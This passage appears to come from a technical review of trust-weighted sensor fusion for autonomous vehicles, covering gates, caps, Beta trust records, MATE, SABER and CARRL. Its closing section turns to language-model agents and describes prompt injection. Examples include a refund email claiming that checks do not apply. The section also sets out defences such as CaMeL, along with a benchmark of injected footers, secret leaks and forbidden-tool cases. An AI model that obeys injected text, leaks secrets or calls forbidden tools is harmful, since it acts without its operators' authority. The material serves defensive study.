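| B's shift multiplied by 0.5 | 0.80 m | 2.40 m | no limit |
| Cap of 0.5 m | 0.50 m | 0.50 m | 0.50 m |

The gate works like the residual test in the previous section. It ignores B when the disagreement exceeds 3.35 metres, three standard deviations of d, and otherwise gives B its full weight. It is easy to compute and test, but like the residual test, it accepts false readings chosen to keep the disagreement just below the threshold.

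A discount reduces a source's weight in proportion to a trust estimate. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy*, apply it to the precision that each drone in a group states. Each drone combines the positions μᵢ it receives, with their error covariances Σᵢ, as

Σ = (Σᵢ ωᵢΣᵢ⁻¹)⁻¹ and μ = Σ(Σᵢ ωᵢΣᵢ⁻¹μᵢ),

where each weight ωᵢ is proportional to the trust in drone i and the weights add up to 1 (the Σᵢ in front of each term in ω stands for adding over the drones). Because of this last condition, a drone that receives the same report by two routes does not mistake the copy for extra precision. But halving the trust in B only reduces its weight from 0.8 to 0.67, and B can undo even that by claiming an error of 0.35 metres instead of 0.5. Multiplying the shift itself by the trust estimate avoids this problem, because a claim of perfect precision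 then still earns B a weight of only 0.5.

A cap limits how far B can move the estimate, whatever B reports. The vehicle has to measure that movement from an estimate made without B. If it measured from the previous combined estimate, a half-metre cap would let an attacker add another half metre ten times a second. A cap also limits B when B is right. If A has drifted by 2 metres, the same cap lets B correct only half a metre of the error. The designer can choose the cap based on the harm it should prevent. For example, a vehicle 2 metres wide in the centre of a 3-metre lane has half a metre to spare on each side, so the cap on sideways shifts should be smaller than that.

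### Switching to protected sensors

A vehicle can also stop using the suspect sensors. *Sensor Switching Control Under Attacks Detectable by Finite Sample Dynamic Watermarking Tests* (Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues, 2019) describes a controller with two sets of sensors, one accurate but open to attack and the other noisier but protected from attack. The controller uses the accurate set while checking it with a secret watermark in the control commands. If the check raises an alarm, the controller switches to the protected set.

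Earlier watermark tests came with guarantees only for an endless series of readings, but a controller must decide after a limited number. Hespanhol and colleagues therefore derived alarm thresholds for n readings, proportional to

√((1 + ρ) log n/n),

where ρ is a setting that the designer chooses. For any positive ρ, a system that nobody attacks raises only a finite number of false alarms, however long it runs. The controller also has to stay on the protected set for a minimum number of steps after each switch. Without this rule, rapid switching could make the vehicle unstable even if it would be stable with either set alone.

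They simulated a car keeping its lane at 10 metres a second. One attack added random errors of up to 15 centimetres to the readings, and the other replaced the readings with those from a simulated journey. In both cases the controller switched almost at once, before the car had moved far off course. The guarantee does not cover this result, because the researchers found the proven thresholds too high for quick detection and set ρ to −0.98, which lowers the thresholds to about a seventh of their values at ρ = 0.

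The simulation's conditions also favoured the method because the protected sensors' errors were only twice as large as the vulnerable sensors', up to 2 centimetres instead of 1. The researchers suggest thinking of the protected set as GPS and the vulnerable one as lidar or camera positioning. GPS is a poor choice for the protected set because an attacker can easily forge or relay its signals. The delivery vehicle's nearest equivalent would be its wheel-speed and motion sensors, but it could not rely on them for long because their position estimate gets worse with every metre travelled.

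### Where authentication enters the calculation

Passing an authentication check is no reason to assume that an observation has a smaller error, so σ stays the same, as with Galileo's tags. Depending on the result, the weight calculation can use authentication as a gate, a prior or a cap.

Data that fails an authentication check should be gated, because it may have come from anyone. Data with no authentication may still be accurate, so a lower prior and a cap suit it better than a gate.

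A valid check should raise the prior only by as much as the risk of forgery in transit had lowered it. Suppose 10 per cent of unsigned readings are forged in transit, and 5 per cent of the rest are false for another reason, such as a staged scene or a dishonest owner. The prior for an unsigned reading is then 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. A signature that rules out forgery raises it only to 0.95. In the earlier example, this slightly increases the effect of a 2-metre lie, from 1.56 metres to 1.59, but fewer attackers can produce a signed lie.

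Authentication therefore matters most in practice for setting the cap on how far a message can move the estimate. A designer might set the cap at 20 centimetres for an unsigned message and 50 for a signed one, and remove it only when a source without the same weaknesses confirms the reading.

### Trust as a running record

The prior need not be a guess, because the vehicle can learn it from a source's record. A common method represents trust as a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 with the density

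θ^(α−1)(1 − θ)^(β−1)/B(α, β),

where θ is the unknown rate at which the source reports correctly and B(α, β) makes the total probability 1. The values α and β act as counts of agreements and disagreements. A source without a record can start at α = β = 1, which makes every rate equally likely. Each agreement with the other evidence then adds 1 to α, and each disagreement adds 1 to β. The mean, α/(α + β), serves as the trust estimate.

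The distribution also shows how much evidence supports the estimate. After 8 agreements and 2 disagreements, the mean is 9/12 = 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.12. After 80 and 20, the mean is 0.79 but the standard deviation is only 0.04. A new source's trust can therefore change quickly, while an attacker who has behaved well for months can disagree many times before losing much trust. Designers counter this by giving old evidence less weight over time and by counting a disagreement more heavily than an agreement.

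### How MATE judges vehicles and objects together

Agreement is harder to define for vehicles at a junction, because each one sees a different part of it. If a car does not report a pedestrian, it may be lying, or a lorry may be blocking its view. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) addresses this with a "multi-agent trust estimator". An agent is any vehicle or roadside sensor that sends its list of detected objects to a central computer. The attacker controls one or more agents and can invent objects, hide real ones or report them in the wrong place. Signatures cannot reveal these false reports, because the attacker has the agents' valid keys.

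MATE repeats these steps for each frame of sensor data:

1. Each agent works out its own field of view from its lidar data. In every direction, the farthest returning point marks how far the agent can see. It sends this outline with its position and its list of objects.
2. The central computer lets old trust fade towards its starting value, for example with α[t] = (1 − ω)α[t−1] + ωα₀ and the same rule for β.
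3. It matches each agent's objects with its own combined list and turns the result into evidence with a value v between 0 and 1 and a confidence c.
4. It updates the trust in each object, then uses the new values to update the trust in each agent.
5. It combines the object positions, giving less weight to agents with low trust.

The third step handles three situations:

| What the agent does | Evidence about the object | Evidence about the agent |
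|---|---|---|
| Reports the object | v = 1 | v = trust in the object |
| Leaves out an object in its field of view | v = 0 | v = 1 − trust in the object |
| Leaves out an object outside its field of view | none | none |

The confidence of the evidence about an object is the trust in the agent that supplied it. An agent thus gains by reporting objects that trusted agents also report, and loses by reporting objects that they should see but do not. The update is

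α → α + Σ cv and β → β + Σ kc(1 − v),

where k is greater than 1 for clearly negative evidence and 1 otherwise.

Suppose k = 3 and a compromised car with a trust of 0.8 reports a pedestrian who isn't there. Two roadside sensors, each with a trust of 0.9, can see the same spot and detect no one. The reported pedestrian starts at α = β = 1. Its α rises to 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 and its β to 1 + 3(0.9 + 0.9) = 6.4, so its trust is 1.8/8.2 = 0.22. If the car's record was α = 8 and β = 2, the car's trust falls from 0.80 to 0.66 in a single frame.

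In the last step, the computer multiplies the Kalman filter's weight for each agent by the agent's trust, raised to a power that the designer can tune. It also flags objects whose trust falls below a threshold but keeps them on its internal list, because they still provide evidence about the agents.

MATE uses two simplifications to keep the calculation fast. It treats all the trust values as independent, although it calculates each partly from the others, so wrongly assigning low trust to a real object can make an honest agent look dishonest. It also updates the values in alternation, and Hallyburton and Pajic have not proved that these updates settle on the right values, although they did in the experiments. Their definition of trust combines competence with integrity, so a dirty lidar can lose trust just as a car that deliberately sends false data does.

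### What the MATE experiments measured

The experiments used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In each of three test scenes, four agents observed a busy junction for about ten seconds, with seven or eight other vehicles nearby. Hallyburton and Pajic had first tuned the settings in several thousand runs with randomly generated attacks. They scored the combined picture by adding position errors to penalties for missed and invented objects, so a lower score is better.

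- One agent invented stationary objects. MATE removed 94 per cent of the additional error that the attack caused.
- Two of the four agents invented objects that moved about at random. Their own error scores rose from about 1.2 to over 7, and MATE reduced the error in the combined picture by 76 per cent on average.
- One agent hid two real objects. The combined picture hardly changed, because other agents still saw them, but the agent's trust fell quickly.

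In the first scene, the trust estimates averaged 87 per cent accuracy for agents and 92 per cent for objects. Accuracy here means how close the estimates came to 1 for honest agents and real objects and to 0 for the others, not the share of attackers that MATE caught.

The second scene is limited evidence that the method can withstand an attacker who controls half the agents, because the two compromised agents did not support each other's false objects. Every honest agent who could see where a false object was supposed to be contradicted it. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that coordinated attackers would be harder to identify unless some of the agents who contradict them already have high trust. A city could provide such agents by giving well-guarded roadside sensors high initial trust. The study did not test this option, or attackers who lie about their field of view.

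The drone study tested the same approach without a central computer. Each drone estimated how trustworthy its neighbours were by comparing their reports with its own where the views of their downward-facing cameras should have overlapped. In a simulated case with 25 drones, some began reporting objects that did not exist after 1.5 seconds. The share of reported objects that were real fell at first with or without trust estimation, but recovered to nearly its earlier level when trust was estimated. Trust accuracy settled at about 80 per cent. It rose steadily as the number of active drones increased from 10 to 50, because more of the cameras' views overlapped. A drone whose view overlapped with no other could not judge its neighbours.

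### One lie among a hundred truths

If each agent has a single trust value, an attacker can lie about only one object and still be trusted. After 99 correct reports and one false one, an agent that started at α = β = 1 has a trust of 100/102, or 0.98. Watching for longer does not help, because if the agent reports on 100 objects in every frame and always hides the same pedestrian, it has 1,980 correct reports and 20 false ones after 20 frames, and its trust is 0.99. A separate record for that pedestrian would contain 20 false reports and no correct ones, for a trust of 1/22, or 0.05.

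Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, call this effect evidence dilution and prove that it occurs whenever unrelated reports are good enough to raise the average. Heavier penalties are a poor remedy because they also fall on honest vehicles that make mistakes. Quadrupling MATE's penalty raised the share of vehicles it flagged from 11 to 36 per cent among those that invented one object, but also from 10 to 32 per cent among honest vehicles.

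Their method, SABER, keeps MATE's general estimate and adds a separate record for suspicious pairs of one vehicle and one object. A CUSUM test, the running total from the previous section, first picks out the pairs with persistent errors. With e = 1 when the vehicle omits an object it should see or reports one that nobody else does, and e = 0 otherwise, each frame adds

e log(p₁/p₀) + (1 − e) log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)),

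where p₀ is the error rate in attack-free data and p₁ is a higher rate that would be suspicious. If p₀ were 0.1 and p₁ were 0.5, each error would add 1.6 and each correct report would subtract 0.6, so occasional mistakes would cancel out. SABER runs this check only for objects close to at least one vehicle, since most honest errors in the researchers' data concerned distant ones.

When the total passes a threshold, the pair gets its own Beta record. SABER calculates from the other vehicles' reports the probability q that the object exists, and leaves out everything that the suspect has ever contributed. It then weights the new evidence by

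λ|2q − 1|,

where λ is a fixed multiplier. If the others are evenly divided, q is 0.5 and the evidence counts for nothing. The vehicle's final trust is the lower of MATE's estimate and its worst pair record, so correct reports about other objects cannot hide the lie. A pair leaves this assessment once the vehicle's reports about the object have agreed with the others' for long enough.

### SABER's gains and conditions

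Liu and colleagues tested SABER on 688 cases from OPV2V, a collection of simulated driving data, in scenes with three to five connected vehicles. Each case had ten normal frames followed by ten frames in which one vehicle sent false data. The vehicles shared either lists of objects or features, which are the intermediate output of their neural networks. The table shows the results for false data about a single object. For features, it covers an attack that alters them to fabricate a chosen result.

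| Attack | Attackers flagged, MATE | Honest vehicles flagged, MATE | Attackers flagged, SABER | Honest vehicles flagged, SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden object, shared lists | 97% | 15% | 90% | 3% |
| Invented object, shared lists | 11% | 10% | 100% | 6% |
| Hidden object, shared features | 95% | 26% | 86% | 1% |
| Invented object, shared features | 34% | 21% | 88% | 1% |

SABER's gain over MATE is largest for invented objects. In MATE, the attacker's own reports help to establish that the object exists, which reduces the penalty for reporting it. The two methods used different alarm thresholds, but SABER's advantage does not depend on that choice. With shared lists, SABER gave the vehicle that invented an object a lower score than a random honest one about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for MATE, which is close to chance.

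The researchers removed parts of SABER one at a time to see which mattered. When all of a vehicle's suspicious pairs shared one record, detection with shared lists fell from 90 to 69 per cent for hidden objects and from 100 to 75 per cent for invented ones. Letting the suspect's reports count towards q reduced detection to 6 per cent for hidden objects and zero for invented ones at the same threshold. LUCIA, an earlier defence that compares the shared features directly, was better than SABER at recognising SOMBRA, an attack that alters the whole feature map to hide an object.

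SABER still raises too many false alarms to exclude vehicles automatically. Before the attacks began, it flagged up to 1.5 per cent of vehicles. If one vehicle in 1,000 were lying, SABER would, at that rate, flag about 15 honest vehicles for each liar. It is therefore better to limit a flagged vehicle's influence than to ignore the vehicle entirely.

SABER also needs time to detect an attacker. With shared lists, it flagged only 1 per cent of vehicles that had invented an object for five frames, 27 per cent at seven frames and all of them at ten. An attacker who moves from one object to another can spread the evidence over several records. SABER also needs other honest vehicles with a good view of the disputed object. If there is only one honest witness, with similar standing to the attacker, SABER may be unable to tell which of them is lying. The tests had a single attacker in each scene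 and measured whether SABER flagged the right vehicle, not how a planner would drive with the result.

Both methods mainly judge whether an object exists, so a vehicle could misreport an object's position without being detected. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a reported outline matched an object if the area they shared was at least 30 per cent of the area they covered together. A report could therefore place a 4.5-metre car up to 2.4 metres ahead of its true position and still count as correct. The vehicle that sent the report would gain trust for agreeing with the others, which would give it more influence over the car's estimated position. MATE's discount would not prevent this, and none of MATE's three test scenes included a displaced object. Capping how far one vehicle can move another's reported position would limit the damage, as would checking the position against the delivery vehicle's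 own lidar when it has a clear view.

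## Making a neural network use trust information

The weighting rules in the previous section contain an explicit number for each source, which a designer can lower when trust falls. A neural network that combines camera images with lidar points usually has no such number. Each sensor's influence depends on millions of parameters that training has already set. Designers can bring in trust at four places:

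| Where trust enters | How it works | What needs retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Before the network | Software removes or replaces distrusted data | Nothing, if the replacement resembles the training data |
| Inside the network | The network multiplies a source's internal features by its trust | At least the layers that combine the sources |
| As an extra input | The network receives the trust score as one more number | Usually the whole network, on data that include false readings |
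| In the planner | The planner compares what would happen if a source were honest and if it were not | Nothing, if the planner calculates with a model; a learned policy needs retraining |

### Filtering before a trained policy

Filtering suits a network that is already in use. In *Trust-Based Information Filtering for Robust Decentralized Execution of Pre-Trained MARL Policies*, Rudzītis and Chiumento (2025) tested it on three simulated drones. The drones had learned through reinforcement learning to fly in a V formation using one another's reported positions, but they had trained only with perfect communication.

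The researchers built the filter by recording 100 normal flights and taking measurements such as how much each observation differed from the previous one. They trained an outlier detector on these measurements. In flight, the filter replaces a suspicious message with an average of recent ones, and the unchanged policy acts on the result. The detector's threshold marks the most unusual 5 per cent of the normal data as outliers, so the filter will also replace some honest messages.

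The filter reduced the average formation error by 9.5 per cent when messages contained random noise, 6.8 per cent when they contained a constant offset, and 3.8 per cent when they were frozen copies of old messages. Overall, the reduction was 6.8 per cent. It was 8.3 per cent when a tenth of the messages were false and 6 per cent when three tenths were.

These gains are small for a detector that scored 0.999 out of 1 at telling false messages from genuine ones. Some of the formation error probably had nothing to do with the false messages, but the replacements may also have been poor, because an average of old positions is itself out of date. This is a likelier explanation than the one Rudzītis and Chiumento suggest, that frozen messages are hard to detect, since the 0.999 score covers frozen messages too. The study used a two-dimensional simulation, and no attacker tried to imitate normal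 messages.

Software can also repair sensor data instead of replacing it. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) does this when a sensor's data is corrupted but not missing, without changing the object detector's parameters.

Another kind of filter examines the policy's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute to reach a decision. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained such detectors on 500 normal moments of simulated motorway driving. Most separated the strongest attacks from normal driving almost perfectly. When a detector raised an alarm, the simulated car stopped in the emergency lane, which prevented crashes.

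However, the researchers set the detector to raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of normal cases. If it checked every step of a 40-step drive and the false alarms were independent, about 98 per cent of normal drives would end in an unnecessary stop. A car that has stopped in the emergency lane also counts as not having crashed, so the low crash rate is weak evidence that the car could still do its job.

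### Why an extra input may do nothing

Supplying trust as an extra input looks simple, but a linear model shows how it can fail. Suppose

y = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + ct,

where z₁ and z₂ are two position readings, and t is 1 if the vehicle trusts the second source and 0 if it does not. Raising z₂ by one metre raises y by w₂ metres, whatever the value of t. The flag can shift the output by c, but it cannot change the weight on z₂.

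The two sources in the previous section have standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 metres. Suppose that one in ten readings from the second source is off by another 6 metres, equally often in either direction. No single shift corrects both directions, so training sets c to zero. Training must also find one value of w₂ for all readings. The false readings raise the second source's average squared error from 0.25 to 3.85, so the best w₂ falls from 0.8 to 1/(1 + 3.85) = 0.21. Even if the flag is always right, the vehicle then makes little use of the genuine readings, and a false one still moves its estimate by 1.2 metres.

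The model needs terms in which t multiplies the readings:

y = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + ct + d₁tz₁ + d₂tz₂.

The weight on z₂ is now w₂ + d₂t, which can be 0.8 for a trusted reading and almost zero for a distrusted one. The term d₁tz₁ adjusts the weight on the first source to match. In this example, the average squared error falls from 0.79 to 0.28 square metres.

A deep network can form such a product itself. Many networks use units that output max(0, x) for an input x. If z₂ lies between 0 and M, the unit

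max(0, z₂ − M(1 − t))

outputs z₂ when t = 1 and 0 when t = 0. But training has a reason to produce this unit only if the data include false readings with low trust. If t is 1 throughout training, ct is just a constant, and nothing determines how the network should respond when t becomes 0.

### Scaling a source's features

Multiplying a source's features by its trust makes the weighting part of the network's architecture. This requires a separate branch for each source, which a language model reading a single stream of text does not have.

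Setting a source's reading to zero can cause a new error. In the linear model with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, two correct readings of 10 metres give an estimate of 10 metres. If the vehicle sets z₂ to zero, the estimate drops to 2 metres. Dividing by the remaining weight, 0.2, restores it to 10, but this simple correction doesn't work for a deep network. Its later layers may have received all-zero lidar features only when the road was empty, or never, so they may respond to a disabled lidar as if nothing were ahead.

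Attention, a common way of combining features, does the division automatically. The network computes a score sᵢ for each source and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Trust tᵢ can enter this calculation as

aᵢ = tᵢe^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ tⱼe^(sⱼ).

If the original weights are 0.2 and 0.8, cutting the second source's trust from 1 to 0.1 changes them to 0.71 and 0.29. Later layers still need training on such mixtures.

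A single trust value per sensor can also be too coarse. If an attacker adds one phantom car to the lidar data, scaling down all the lidar data also reduces the influence of the correct data about everything else. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) criticises earlier methods for judging reliability by whole sensor or whole scene. It favours a map with a separate reliability value for each cell, which the planner can also use.

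### What a gate learns from clean data

Many fusion networks already compute weights for their sources, through attention or gating (multiplying features by learned factors between 0 and 1). But a network trained only on genuine observations won't necessarily give a false source less weight, because training adjusts the weights to reduce ordinary errors. The network can learn that a camera identifies objects better than radar does, or that lidar is less useful in fog. It has no examples of false observations to learn from, so it may give a sharp forged image more weight than a blurred genuine one.

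*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how five existing networks respond to false data. The researchers altered recorded images or radar points from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, but never both at once. The table shows how the results of four of the networks changed from their results on clean data. It gives the change in accuracy for CRN and RADIANT, which detect objects, and the change in average error for the other two, which estimate distances.

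| Network and how it combines the sensors | Weakest camera motion blur | Strongest camera motion blur | 70% of radar points removed | Radar distances wrong by 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRN (attention) | accuracy −14% | accuracy −25% | accuracy −3% | accuracy −8% |
| RADIANT (feature matching) | accuracy −20% | accuracy −25% | accuracy −3% | accuracy −4% |
| Cam&mmWave (gating) | error +251% | error +412% | error +3% | error +13% |
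| DORN (joining features late) | error +104% | error +333% | error +2% | error +17% |

Learned weights did not protect CRN or Cam&mmWave against a bad camera image because, as Zhou and colleagues explain, these networks depend mainly on the camera. They filter the sparse radar points and give doubtful ones less weight, and detectors often keep only the points that match an object the camera has already found. This limits the damage from false radar data but not from a false image.

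The size of the difference is less certain because blur and missing radar points have no common scale. The researchers also blurred only the front camera, one of six in nuScenes. Both detectors levelled off at about three quarters of their clean accuracy under almost every strong camera attack, perhaps because the other cameras still worked. Blur mostly removes information, but an attacker may want to add a convincing false object.

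A network that favours sources which agree has a different weakness, because an attacker can make false observations agree. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes coordinated camera and lidar attacks that inserted false cars and pedestrians into recorded scenes. The perception model detected 342 of the 400 false objects as real.

### Training with missing and false sources

Sometimes removing a sensor's data during training, a method called modality dropout, helps a network handle the loss of a sensor. *MambaFusion* (2026) used it with a dropout probability of 15 per cent. The network kept 85 per cent of its detection accuracy without the cameras and 67 per cent without the lidar.

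Which sensor is missing in training also matters. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) recommends giving the network both sensors in half of the examples, only the camera in a quarter and only the lidar in a quarter. When the lidar was never removed, the network handled the loss of one sensor better than the loss of the other. The study also compared ways of combining the sensors, using the same data, training schedule and random seed for each. On a 100-point accuracy scale, its own method beat the best alternative by 0.4 points with both sensors working, 2.2 without lidar and 3.2 without the camera.

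Missing sensor data are easier to handle than false data because the network can detect that they are absent. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) covers missing and corrupted sensors and reports that attention and simple averaging were the most stable ways to combine corrupted data. The corruptions included fog, motion blur and the loss of some lidar beams, none of which an attacker had designed to mislead the network.

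To teach a network to use trust scores, designers need training data that includes false readings and scores from the estimator the vehicle will actually use, including the estimator's mistakes. In the linear example, the best weight for a trusted reading is 0.8 if the flag is always right, but only 0.51 if 2 per cent of trusted readings are off by 6 metres. A network trained with perfect flags would therefore rely too heavily on readings that the real estimator had wrongly approved.

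### Weighting the training examples themselves

Trust scores can also determine how much each training example influences the model. *Towards trust-based data weighting in machine learning* (Murphy, Roedig and colleagues, 2023) tested this on two models simpler than neural networks. One predicted house prices in California, and the other predicted the occupations of a Portuguese bank's customers.

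The researchers marked between 10 and 90 per cent of the training entries as suspect. They moved about half of the suspect houses two degrees north and gave each suspect customer a random occupation. They then compared three ways of training: using all entries equally, discarding the suspect ones, and giving suspect entries a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 10.

Weighting entries by trust generally gave the best predictions. Discarding suspect entries did little harm when there were few of them, but the model got worse as the training set shrank. Treating all entries equally worked badly because the altered ones distorted the model.

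The experiment favoured weighting because the trust scores were known in advance, about half of the suspect houses were unaltered, and the other fields of every suspect entry were still correct. An attacker who wrote the suspect entries from scratch could leave out anything useful. A fixed ratio of 10 to 1 also protects less as the share of suspect data grows. If the weights multiply each entry's influence, suspect entries have 9 per cent of the total influence when they are half the data and 47 per cent when they are nine tenths of it. Weighting the training examples does not teach the model to respond to trust scores on the road.

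### Planning with doubt about a source

A planner can take account of trust without any change to the perception network. Suppose another car reports by radio that a lorry has broken down round a bend, 30 metres ahead of the delivery vehicle. Keeping speed is worth d − 20 points if the lorry is d metres away, and slowing down is worth 5 points whatever the distance. If the report is false, the lorry is only 10 metres away. With a probability p that the other car is honest, keeping speed is worth

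10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10,

which is better than slowing down if p is above 0.75. At p = 0.9 it is worth 8 points.

The vehicle could also lose 1 point by waiting until its own camera can see round the bend, and then choose. This is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 − 1 = 8.5 points, the most of the three options. A planner that receives only one combined distance cannot calculate the benefit of waiting, because that distance does not show that there are two possibilities.

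Francos, Garces and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*, tested a simpler form of trust-aware planning. They simulated 35 honest taxis in central San Francisco, with demand from real taxi records. Compromised taxis reported that they were at a customer's pickup point, received the job and never collected the customer. One compromised taxi was enough to make waiting and cancelled requests keep growing.

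The defence estimates each taxi's trust from its location signals and pickup record, then classifies the taxi as cooperative, suspect or adversarial. The planner permanently removes adversarial taxis but treats suspects as fully available. Location signals exposed attackers faster when their reported positions were far from their true ones, while pickup records also exposed attackers who reported positions close to their true ones. Using both kinds of evidence gave the lowest costs.

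Removal mattered most for a planner that uses rollout, testing possible assignments in simulated futures. These simulations assumed that every taxi would obey, so undetected attackers could make rollout perform worse than a simple planner that does not look ahead. Removing the attackers corrected the assumption but did not clear the backlog. With a 10-minute lookahead, cancellations could keep rising even after the removal, but with longer lookaheads they leveled off. Rollout clearly beat the simple planner in a test with 49 honest taxis, one attacker and a 30-minute lookahead.

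Detection was slow because the location check needs 67 one-minute observations to classify a taxi. The pickup check flags a taxi only when its average trust is 0.1 or less. With the published settings, a taxi that never collects anyone reaches this level after 32 penalties, and each genuine pickup allows nine more penalties. An attacker who served an occasional customer could therefore go undetected for much longer, but Francos and colleagues did not test this. Their simulator also generated the location evidence from the taxis' true positions, whereas a real operator would need an independent source.

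### CARRL and the worst case

An older approach does without trust estimates and assumes that any input may be wrong by a limited amount. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call their version CARRL. It works with a trained network that predicts a value Q(s, a), the expected future reward of taking action a in state s. If the vehicle observes ŝ, and each input i may be off by up to εᵢ, CARRL looks for the action with the largest value of

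min Q(s, a) over all s with |sᵢ − ŝᵢ| ≤ εᵢ.

Finding the exact minimum takes too long for real-time control. CARRL instead passes the range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer, and replaces each nonlinear unit with straight lines that enclose its output. This gives a guaranteed lower bound for each action, though the bound may be too pessimistic. The method doesn't require retraining the network, but it does require the network's parameters and a finite list of actions.

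In the lorry example, if the error bound is 4 metres, keeping speed has a worst-case value of 6 points, so CARRL keeps speed. If the bound is 6 metres, the worst-case value is 4 points and CARRL slows down. It would slow down even if the other car had been right 99 times out of 100, because the method ignores probabilities.

CARRL also certifies a limit on how much worse the chosen action can be than the best action for the true state. The limit is the highest upper bound on any action's value minus the lower bound on the chosen action's value. With a 4-metre error bound, keeping speed is worth between 6 and 14 points, so the limit is 14 − 6 = 8 points. The actual loss is zero, because keeping speed is worth more than slowing down at every distance in the range. The certificate also assumes that the network's values are correct.

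The first CARRL paper, *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), tested the method on balancing a pole, with a maximum score of 200. An ordinary network scored 199 with clean observations and 141 with random errors of up to 0.25. CARRL scored 180 under the same errors, with its error bound set to 0.05. Its guarantee therefore did not cover the larger errors in the test, so the improvement is evidence only that some caution helps.

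Too much caution can stop a system from doing its job. MIT AeroAstro's *Algorithm helps artificial intelligence systems dodge “adversarial” inputs* describes simulated agents that had to swap places without colliding. As the assumed error grew, the agent using CARRL took a wider path around the other and eventually avoided its destination.

Because each input has its own bound, a designer could give the delivery vehicle's lidar a small one and radio messages a large one. But a bound can't express how often a source is honest. A source that is honest 90 per cent of the time may be accurate to half a metre when it is honest and wrong by any amount otherwise. A small bound leaves the vehicle unprotected against the false reports, while a bound large enough to cover them makes CARRL choose as if the source had reported nothing.

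## Text inputs to language-model agents

The company that runs the delivery vehicle might also use a language-model agent to pay its suppliers. An agent is a program that gives text to a language model and carries out the actions the model proposes, such as sending an email or making a payment. Its observations are emails, web pages and the outputs of tools, which are other programs the agent calls, for example to search a database.

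The application around the model knows which channel each text came from, because it fetched the email from a mail server and the payment rules from the company's own files. It then joins the texts into one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and the model computes its answer from the whole sequence. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, write this as

z = concat(I, O),

where I stands for the trusted instructions and O for the untrusted observations. Inside the model, attention lets the tokens of O influence the tokens that follow. Unlike a lidar in a fusion network, O has no branch of its own that a designer could scale down.

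Prompt injection is text in the data that the model treats as an instruction. If a customer emails to ask for a refund and adds that the usual checks do not apply, the model may skip the checks as if the company had told it to. The attacker only has to write something that the agent will read, and does not need to break into any system.

### Authority and credibility

Suppose the company orders a new lidar for €4,000, and a clerk at the supplier mistypes the amount. The supplier sends a signed email with an invoice for €40,000. The email is authentic, but the supplier has no authority over the agent, and the amount is wrong.

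Authority is permission to give the agent instructions. Credibility is how likely a source's statements are to be true. The two can differ widely for the same text:

| Text | May it instruct the agent? | Is it likely to be true? |
|---|---|---|
| The company's payment rules | Yes | They set rules and report few facts |
| An employee's request | Yes, within the employee's job | Usually |
| The company's record of the order | No | Very likely |
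| The supplier's signed invoice | No | Usually, but not this time |
| An unknown web page | No | Uncertain |

Credibility is a matter of degree, so a trust estimate suits it, but a source does not gain authority by being accurate. If a supplier has sent 500 correct invoices, the agent has good reason to believe its prices, but the supplier still may not raise the agent's payment limit. An agent that ignores every injected instruction could still pay €40,000 on an incorrect invoice, because the error is a wrong number rather than an instruction.

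### Defences inside and outside the model

| Defence | How it works | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Marking channels | The application puts labels or delimiters around untrusted text | How the model responds to the labels |
| Training the model to rank sources | Training rewards answers that follow the higher-ranked source | How well the training carries over to new text |
| Filtering | Software deletes suspicious or forbidden text before the model reads it | The filter's accuracy |
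| Tracking data flow | Code records where each value came from and stops untrusted data from selecting actions | The code and its labels of origin |
| Signing messages between tools | Code checks a tag on each tool's output | The keys and the code |

*TrustJev* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods that mark channels or train the model. Spotlighting marks untrusted content in the input. StruQ uses delimiters that only the application can insert and trains the model on examples that contain injections. SecAlign trains the model to prefer the answer to the legitimate request over the answer to the injected one. ASIDE rotates the vectors that represent data tokens, so every token is marked with its channel. In all four, the untrusted text still reaches the model, and the protection depends on what the model has learned to do with it.

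CaMeL tracks data flow outside the model. For the lidar invoice, a system of this kind would work as follows:

1. One model reads only the employee's request and writes a short program: read the invoice, find the amount, compare it with the order, and pay the supplier's stored account.
2. A second model, which cannot call any tools, reads the email and returns the amount.
3. Ordinary code runs the program and keeps a label of origin on every value. It refuses a payment if, for example, the account number came from the email.

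The first model never reads the email, so text in the email cannot add a step to the program, but it can still supply a false amount.

Software tools can sign the messages they exchange, using the methods of vehicle networks. The order database could attach a message authentication code to each result, computed over the result and the request number. The application would verify the code before passing the result to the model. This would stop a compromised program between the database and the application from altering the result or presenting an email as a database record. But it would not stop an instruction injected into a web page, because a search tool can sign the page with the instruction in it, just as a lidar can sign a phantom point.

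### Asking the model and removing the text

In May 2026, Alpay and Alpay built three tests to compare marking with removal. In the first, the model summarises a document whose footer tells it to print a marker. In the second, it answers a question about one customer while the input also contains another customer's secret. In the third, it is allowed to use one tool, but a tool's output names a forbidden one. An attack counts as successful if an exact string, such as the secret, appears in the answer.

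Each test had eight attack cases, each paired with a similar harmless case. The researchers ran every case on two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, with no defence and with each of five defences, for 576 runs in total. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of 16.

| Defence | Printed the marker | Revealed the secret | Chose the forbidden tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 15 |
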